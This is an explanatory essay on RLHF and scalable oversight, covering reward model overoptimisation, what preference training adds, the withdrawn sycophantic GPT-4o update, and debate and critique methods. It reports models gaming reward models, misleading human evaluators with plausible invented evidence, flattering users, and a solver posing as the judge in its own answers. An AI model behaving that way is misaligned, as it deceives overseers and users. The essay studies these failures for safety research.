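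The declines that Gao and colleagues measured then need another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores replies perfectly if they are more than one standard deviation from average, and adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the scores of the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores belong almost entirely to mediocre replies with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores yields average quality. A reward model with unbiased, light-tailed errors can therefore still fail under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

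*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and related methods. Quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The paper calls this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but that name overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four cases. The theorem is useful in practice because a single turning point is easy to search for. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from samples that have both a proxy score and a true score, so a developer still needs some trustworthy measure of quality.

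Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the optimal policy raises average reward by exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the first three-answer example, the divergences are 4.47 and 5.38 nats and β is 0.1, which gives 0.1 × 9.85 = 0.985, matching the rise from 0.011 to 0.996. The identity holds for any reward, so it can't show whether the gain is real. To examine that, they compare a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a proxy, and find that the difference depends on exp(error/β). At β = 0.1, overrating a reply by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 2.7, while overrating it by 1 multiplies it by 22,026. Halving β raises the second multiplier to 485 million. The loss of true quality can't keep growing at that rate if quality has a lower bound, but the exponential explains how a few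 rare, overrated replies can dominate a policy so suddenly.

They also compared real methods with the theoretical limit, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarising and a 7-billion-parameter one for safety. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL divergence tested. PPO and two alternatives fell well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. So the optimiser also limits how efficiently a model earns reward. The experiments don't show whether a better optimiser would improve alignment, because they measured the same reward that the methods were optimising. A more efficient optimiser would also reach the reward model's errors at a lower KL divergence.

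### How far the remedies go

The KL penalty is the standard remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, but the penalised ones had higher proxy scores, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats the penalty as a complement to better reward models. The penalty determines how far the policy moves, and a better reward model increases how much the policy improves per nat of movement.

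How far the policy should move depends on how much preference data stands behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a formula for this. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget, p the share of all replies that are relevant to a given request and σ the spread of true quality among replies, then

gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

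Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further cannot raise the upper bound on the gain and risks overoptimisation. In the most generous case, p = 1, 30,000 comparisons support about 11 nats and a gain of at most 4.7σ, while 300,000 support 13.3 nats and at most 5.2σ. More labels keep helping, unlike in Cao's argument, where the floor is fixed, but ten times as many raise the bound by only about 10%.

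The proof assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about replies outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise to new replies and could in principle beat the bound, but the experiments suggest that its general shape still holds. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score. They tested best-of-n and direct reweighting of replies, which is a cleaner setting than PPO.

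Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for this. Eisenstein and colleagues then tested it with 25 reward models for each task and model size, building five from each of five language models that they had trained from scratch and that differed only in their random seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 replies, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different replies more than half the time. The preference data had determined little about how the models scored unfamiliar replies, and the ordinary test data did not reveal this.

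Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but they failed wherever all the members shared a mistake. For example, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues predicts these failures. As an ensemble grows, the policy converges on the one that the members' average score would produce, at a rate of 1/√n for n members. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between members, so in the three-answer example, a hundred reward models that all overrate the flawed answer by the same amount would do no better than one.

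Collecting fresh labels addresses the problem more directly, because people can mark down whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their law for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the same distance d in k rounds, retraining the reward model each time, final quality rises by b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, quality is 4.2 after one round and 7.7 after four. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Even on those assumptions, each extra round adds less quality than the one before.

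In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy with four rounds of new labels. After the first round, true quality fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed above that level even at high divergence. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor mostly failed to recover. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "human" labels, so the results don't account for raters getting tired or changing their standards.

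Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's replies become the reward model's next training data. Standard methods ignore this influence and treat the reward model as fixed while the policy learns. In their analysis, a policy that exploits a blind spot fills the new data with exploitative replies, and retraining on them can strengthen the error. Their small-scale tests suggest that this is most likely when the reward model lacks the capacity to represent what people want. They propose a penalty on the policy's influence over the next reward model, which prevented this collapse in simple simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Wolf and colleagues saw steady improvement under broadly similar conditions, so retraining is far from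 certain to cause collapse.

### How much optimisation a reward must withstand

Alignment researchers disagree about whether RLHF has made any progress on reward specification. Its defenders judge a reward by how much optimisation it withstands before the results go wrong. Earlier rewards, such as game scores or bonuses for exploring, mostly held up because the environments were too simple for anything to go badly wrong. The defenders cite the simulated robot's backflip, which a learned reward produced. They expect better feedback to let rewards withstand more optimisation, and much of the work in practical RLHF already goes into getting people to reward the right things. The smaller b that Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models is progress by this measure.

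Critics answer that RLHF is ordinary reinforcement learning in which a person presses the reward button. Animal trainers have used the same method for centuries, and it doesn't specify when the person should press. Discussions of AI risk used this method as an example of the problem long before anyone applied it to language models. In one old thought experiment, a system learns to recognise smiling people from labelled photographs, with smiles standing in for happiness. Even a million photographs might not teach it to reject a microscopic smiley face, since none appeared in training, and a system powerful enough to make such faces would then fill the world with them. Critics also say that if the backflip counts as progress on alignment, so does every other new ability.

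A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the critics some formal support. The paper calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Across all possible policies, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies equally. Every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" to be a useful definition of a good proxy. The theorem proves that a harmful policy exists, but not that training will find it, and the 2022 paper also considers narrower sets of policies. A policy held within a few nats of a sensible starting model may never get near the harmful ones.

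The critics' claim that a sufficiently strong optimiser breaks any such proxy is thus close to a mathematical fact, and it is compatible with the defenders' claim that some proxies last longer than others. The two sides disagree about how much optimisation a reward will need to withstand. Defenders often set the bar at AI systems good enough to do most alignment research. If a starting model already gives suitable replies one time in a thousand, RLHF needs to move it only about 7 nats to make it give them consistently. If it gives them one time in a billion, even the most efficient method needs nearly 21 nats, and the bound from Aouad and colleagues would then require at least 500 million comparisons, or a reward model that generalises much better than their theory allows. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth for work at that level.

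Few experiments have tested more capable policies. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training, since it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging for the defenders, because one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. But neither policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the researchers warn that their laws may not hold for systems that can.

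All these experiments also treat the gold model as the truth. Real raters choose in a few minutes, and their choices are themselves a proxy for what careful people would conclude with unlimited time and help. Gao and colleagues name the gap between those choices and conclusions as the main limitation of their study. A reward model that reproduced the raters' choices perfectly would remove all the overoptimisation they measured but would not narrow this gap.

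## What training on human preferences adds to a model's abilities

Even a reward that fails under heavy optimisation might make a model more capable before it fails. The best-known evidence that training on human preferences adds ability comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who found in 2022 that labellers preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, favoured it about as strongly.

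### Preferred replies and benchmark scores

The requests in these comparisons came from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of such requests called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, like the career request, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. When GPT-3 lost, it often hadn't attempted the task. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A small model that attempts the task will usually beat a large one that doesn't, so the labellers' preference mainly shows which model is more useful to someone making a request.

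Public benchmarks, which compare answers with a fixed key, are a better test of ability. The scores below are for prompts without worked examples. F1 and BLEU measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | Plain RLHF, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation (% correct) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
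| SQuADv2: reading comprehension (F1) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about figures in a passage (F1) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The small InstructGPT that labellers preferred scored far below the large GPT-3 on all four benchmarks. It also scored below the small GPT-3 on three of them and only 0.3 points above it on HellaSwag. At the larger size, plain RLHF halved the DROP score. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". They reduced it by continuing to train the model to predict ordinary text during reinforcement learning, with eight text examples for every reply that the reward model scored. The InstructGPT columns include this extra training. Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger did not reverse the losses in the small model.

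Part of InstructGPT's drop in benchmark scores probably reflects how the model phrased its answers, since the drop shrank when the prompt included worked examples. With those examples, the large InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuADv2 and 33.3 on DROP, while GPT-3 scored 69.8 and 35.3.

Worked examples can also reproduce some of the gains. In a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the small GPT-3 scored 59% and the small InstructGPT 81%, but GPT-3 reached 84% when its prompt included a few examples. The large InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that cuts the gap between them from 1.73 to 0.90, so the better prompt produced about half of the improvement that labellers saw, without further training.

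The study's strongest evidence that preference training adds ability comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. The large GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of them, the supervised model 27% and InstructGPT 69%, so reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the gain. Comparisons on 33,000 requests are unlikely to have taught the model the facts behind these questions. More probably, its original training text contained both the facts and the misconceptions, and the labellers' preferences trained it to give the facts. That would still make the model more reliable, which matters for most definitions of AGI, but it would draw on knowledge the model had already gained from text prediction.

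Consistent with this reading, reinforcement learning for the large InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture on the website of Lambert's book, lists the early improvements as better format, better style and a better product for everyday use.

Training on labellers' preferences can also teach a model habits that hide its knowledge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 responded that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT responded that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

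### A Go program trained on opinions

InstructGPT was an early model, and its results leave open what longer preference training could achieve. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024) that it could not achieve much more. He compares it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo improved by playing games and learning from who won. Karpathy imagines training it with RLHF instead:

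1. Developers show people pairs of board positions and ask which they like better.
2. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, they fit a reward model to this "vibe check".
3. They train the program to make moves that lead to positions with high scores.

Karpathy thinks this program would have been nowhere near as good as AlphaGo, for two reasons. People may like positions that lose, so their opinion is only a proxy for winning. The program would also game the reward model by finding strange positions that happen to score very high but that nobody would like. He considers this the much worse problem. He writes that language models do the same and may start answering many requests with "The the the the the the", so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

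Gaming the reward model limits how long training can run. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that larger reward models and fresh labels postpone it, but neither solves the proxy problem. If Go players as a group overvalue some kind of position, the program will aim for it, however well the reward model predicts their opinions.

A proxy built from people's opinions can still judge better than those people. Suppose each player picks the better of two positions 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of eleven players would then be right 92% of the time, and a reward model fitted to many players' choices learns something close to the majority view. Looking ahead can also make up for crude judgement. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used a scoring formula designed largely by people, yet it beat the world champion in 1997 because it could examine far more continuations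 than a person can. But similar methods never worked well in Go.

Karpathy gives another reason why a model might do better than its raters. An average labeller would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick a good one from several candidates. He calls this difference the generator-discriminator gap, and it's his favourite explanation of why RLHF helps.

Labellers could help a model surpass their own ability by recognising good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Suppose the model writes 16 poems whose quality is normally distributed, and the random error in the labeller's ratings varies as much as the poems' quality does. The labeller's favourite is expected to be about 1.25 standard deviations better than the model's average. A labeller who writes only as well as that average would be choosing work well above their own. Developers could train the model towards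 such poems and repeat the process, and the model would keep improving for as long as the labeller could tell better poems from worse ones. The simulated robot that learned a backflip is a real example, since its raters could recognise a backflip without knowing how to control the robot's joints.

Unfinished games of Go are an unusually hard case for this argument. Judging positions is about as hard as playing, because a player who could always tell which of two positions was better could play perfectly by comparing the positions that each legal move leads to. If the raters compared finished games instead, anyone who knew the rules could see who had won, and their preferences would nearly match the true reward. The thought experiment makes RLHF look weak partly because people rate the games before they can judge them well. But much skilled work has the same difficulty, because people must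 rate a business plan or a proposed experiment before anyone knows how it will turn out.

Karpathy concluded that a language model trained on real rewards would have a good chance of beating humans at open-ended problem solving. He added that nobody had convincingly shown such training in an open domain at scale. Developers have since used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a large scale. Karpathy later became sceptical of reinforcement learning for language models more generally, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM training*.

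### Whether RLHF brought AGI closer

A training method can hasten AGI without adding any ability if it makes existing models more profitable and so attracts money to build better ones. In early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, alignment researchers argued over whether RLHF had done this. A researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 thought it had made little commercial difference so far. The researcher argued that imitation learning (training on examples of good replies, as in supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became important to their products. Critics answered that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

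OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. The former OpenAI researcher saw only modest differences between the models and gave other explanations for ChatGPT's success: it was built for conversation, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. But the comparison is weak evidence of what human preferences add, because people had also rated the replies that text-davinci-002 learned to imitate. The two models' training data may also have differed.

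The InstructGPT results suggest that imitation is less adequate. Labellers preferred the large InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, a gap of about 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. InstructGPT's total lead over GPT-3 was 1.73 on the same scale, so reinforcement learning contributed more to that lead than imitation did. This may overstate the value of reinforcement learning to customers, since it trained the model specifically to please labellers.

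Critics also argued that RLHF was commercially valuable less for improving the average reply than for reducing the number of disastrous ones. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Some critics took this as showing what happens when a company releases a chatbot without RLHF. But they were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it, and others thought poor training examples could explain the behaviour.

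The main critic estimated that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by about $10 billion, in a year when the total might be $200 billion to $500 billion. The former OpenAI researcher was willing to accept an increase of that size, 2% to 5%, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. The researcher estimated that releasing ChatGPT would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks in total. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, expecting the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does and seeing some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

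Only part of those figures is due to RLHF. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it, which would come to at least four to eight weeks. The researcher guessed that their own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days. They also argued that holding RLHF back would have delayed powerful AI very little, because people would have kept underestimating language models and then invested faster once they realised their mistake.

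These figures are informed guesses at best, since nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI did not release ChatGPT. Even the critic's case gives little support to the claim that RLHF adds to a model's abilities, because it requires only that RLHF made a capable model pleasant and safe enough to sell.

### Schulman on what will be left for people

John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and the 2022 study of overoptimisation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), an interview published in September, Schulman describes a cycle in which a new model appears, people say "This is AGI", and after about a month it "starts to feel dumb". He thinks models are held back by their weakest points, such as poor judgement and an inability to check their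 own work well enough. Making a model better at chat would not necessarily fix either weakness.

In 2024, Schulman described the purpose of chat training to Patel in similar terms, as "producing outputs that humans will like and find useful". daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI* (2026) attributes a stronger opinion to him, that conversational ability and general intelligence are different and that improving one does not produce the other. This second-hand summary doesn't quote him, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks.

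张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* (2026), a Chinese account of the September interview, reports that Schulman expects AI to outperform top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer within three to four years. He also recalls that in OpenAI's early days, some people doubted that predicting text could lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text make up so little of what the model has to predict. They expected to need a better training objective. Text prediction worked anyway, and it gave models abilities that nobody had good reason to expect. Schulman thinks reinforcement learning has brought benefits but has also made models reuse the same story themes and characters' names.

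According to 张, Schulman believes that even if AI does all the technical work, the last task left to people will be to define what they want. He considers this the first part of alignment, separate from getting a model to pursue a goal that someone has already chosen. As evidence, he points out that post-training teams need many members because people must decide how a model should behave in countless situations. If he is right, human judgement will still be necessary when it no longer adds to a model's abilities. His view also suggests that a more accurate reward model would not be enough for alignment, because it could predict raters' choices perfectly even where nobody has yet worked out the right choice.

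## When people cannot tell good work from bad

Even where a right answer exists, raters may fail to recognise it, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce their mistakes. Suppose a railway company asks a model for an 80-page report on whether an old steel bridge can carry heavier freight trains. One version says it can, but a calculation on page 61 uses the strength of modern steel, which the bridge doesn't contain. Another correctly says that nobody can tell without testing the metal. Raters have an hour to compare the two, and 70% prefer the confident version.

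A perfect Bradley-Terry reward model would score the confident report log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, above the cautious one. If the KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the confident report over the cautious one by exp(8.47), or about 4,800. A starting model that wrote the cautious report 100 times as often as the confident one would become a trained model that wrote the confident report about 48 times as often as the cautious one.

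### How RLHF misled its evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in real people. They applied RLHF to models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators for this task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

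For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general chat preferences. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, which resembled the tests that students wrote. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

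| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

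The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

Before RLHF, when the reading model defended a wrong answer, it often contradicted itself or invented nonsensical evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. The programming model began to write more tangled code, so students relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

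When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. They changed only the reward, so this is good evidence for the bottleneck claim in its broad sense, which includes the raters' judgement. The short time limits made the evaluators' job harder than it had to be, and the reading task's answer key came from people who had no time limit. But extra time helps only if raters could eventually find the mistake, and they may not be able to when the work is beyond human expertise.

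### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Ratings can also mislead when users enjoy being agreed with. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

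OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

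The checks before release had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user ratings. Unlike in the case of the bridge report, some people could already tell that something was wrong. OpenAI could have avoided the release by giving more weight to their judgement, without any new method for helping raters.

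### Recursive reward modelling

Scalable oversight aims to help people judge work they can't judge unaided. The simplest approach is to let the rater consult a chatbot. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or people without it. Most such research relies on "sandwiching", in which researchers choose tasks that experts can already judge, then test whether non-experts with AI help reach the experts' answers. Julian Michael, who ran some of the main debate experiments, explains the method in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

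Leike and colleagues proposed training the helpers first. Applied to the bridge report, recursive reward modelling would go as follows:

1. Developers use ordinary RLHF to train helpers for jobs that people can judge, such as summarising a chapter or checking a table of figures.
2. A more capable model writes several versions of the report. The rater sees them together with the helpers' summaries and checks.
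3. Developers fit a reward model to the rater's assisted comparisons and train the report-writing model against it.
4. That model then helps people judge something harder, such as a plan for rebuilding the whole line.

The helpers earn reward for help that people rate highly, and the report-writing model earns reward for reports that people prefer after receiving that help. Honest help earns the most reward if people can judge each small job reliably and the jobs together cover everything that matters.

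Covering everything may be the harder condition to meet. If nobody thinks to check whether the river has worn away the bridge's foundations, the model gets no reward for getting this right. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of checks and another look for omissions. Sceptics reply that noticing a missing check can take a deeper understanding of bridges than writing a report that passes the known ones. In that case, evaluation is no longer easier than production, and the whole scheme assumes that it is.

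Leike and colleagues also leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one level to the next. If each level judges correctly 95% of the time and every mistake carries upwards, ten levels give a correct result about 60% of the time. Helpers that look for one another's mistakes might prevent this.

They use an analogy from logic to explain why the extra levels could be powerful. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for an x that satisfies the user's test φ, written ∃x φ(x). Adding a helper turns this into ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). If x is a report and y is an objection, the formula means that some report survives every objection. The person no longer has to think of the objections, only to judge whether the report survives them.

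### Critique models

A critique model is trained to find those objections. The rater sees the bridge report and a short list of alleged flaws, such as the wrong grade of steel on page 61. In the basic version, the critic earns reward when the rater checks a flaw and finds it real, and the report-writing model earns reward for reports that still look good after criticism. This works if checking a flaw is easier than finding it, as it is here, because the rater only has to compare one number with the bridge's records.

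*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so more capable models don't automatically make oversight easier.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model supplied an answer and a critique, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points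 less often. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment also involved no training, so the critics could not learn which false objections a judge would believe.

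### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the bridge case, one system defends the report's conclusion and the other attacks it. The judge sees the question and the exchange. Each system earns reward only by winning, so the debate is zero-sum.

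The critic says that page 61 uses the wrong steel. The defender can concede or insist that the figure matches the bridge's records, which the judge can check by reading a single line. Longer disputes can narrow in the same way. If each exchange halves the disputed material, seven exchanges reduce 80 pages to less than one. The honest debater wins if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

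Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfectly played debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In an early experiment, two agents debated by revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

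The original theory assumes perfect play, which might require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of computing steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. Researchers have also worried about obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that the honest debater cannot locate. A later variant, prover-estimator debate, aims to reduce this risk.

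A more practical worry is what debaters learn when developers train them to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The model acts as a solver, which sees the problem and writes a solution, and as a critic, which sees both and writes a critique. The judge reads everything and votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes it receives, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not to set rewards.

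Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training with a reward based on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks without an answer key. Some of the stability may have come from slower training, since the debate runs used a lower learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic.

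This is encouraging for the bottleneck claim, but the critic did not become honest. In trial runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate with long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. The researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words or fewer, which left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with a limit, it learned to quibble over the wording of problems, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. When the judge was weaker, it invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of that judge's weakness, but the solver then also turned to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such limits will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

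### Trials with human judges

Most human trials compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where the rater hears only from the model being evaluated. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in an earlier consultancy experiment happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

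Early debate trials often asked judges about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate did better than consultancy in several of these trials, but Elasky and colleagues note that its advantage shrank when judges could see the text. Part of the benefit apparently came from debaters quoting useful passages. The bridge report is more like the harder case, where judges can see the text, because the rater has all 80 pages and still can't find the mistake.

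Two later trials measured judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In both trials the judge chose between two answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

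| Trial | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started out right abandoned their answer about half the time. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and about 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point advantage could have been chance.

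Carro and colleagues' result looks large partly because the debate group started below 50% accuracy. Judges who finish at 57.6% still provide a poor training signal, although weighted voting brought groups to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Developers who want to automate oversight therefore can't assume that debate will help the judge they choose.

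*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest between models with a method based on human mediation. The method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. If this result also holds when models are trained with the method, it would weaken the case for rewarding models for winning.

### Whether persuasion outruns truth

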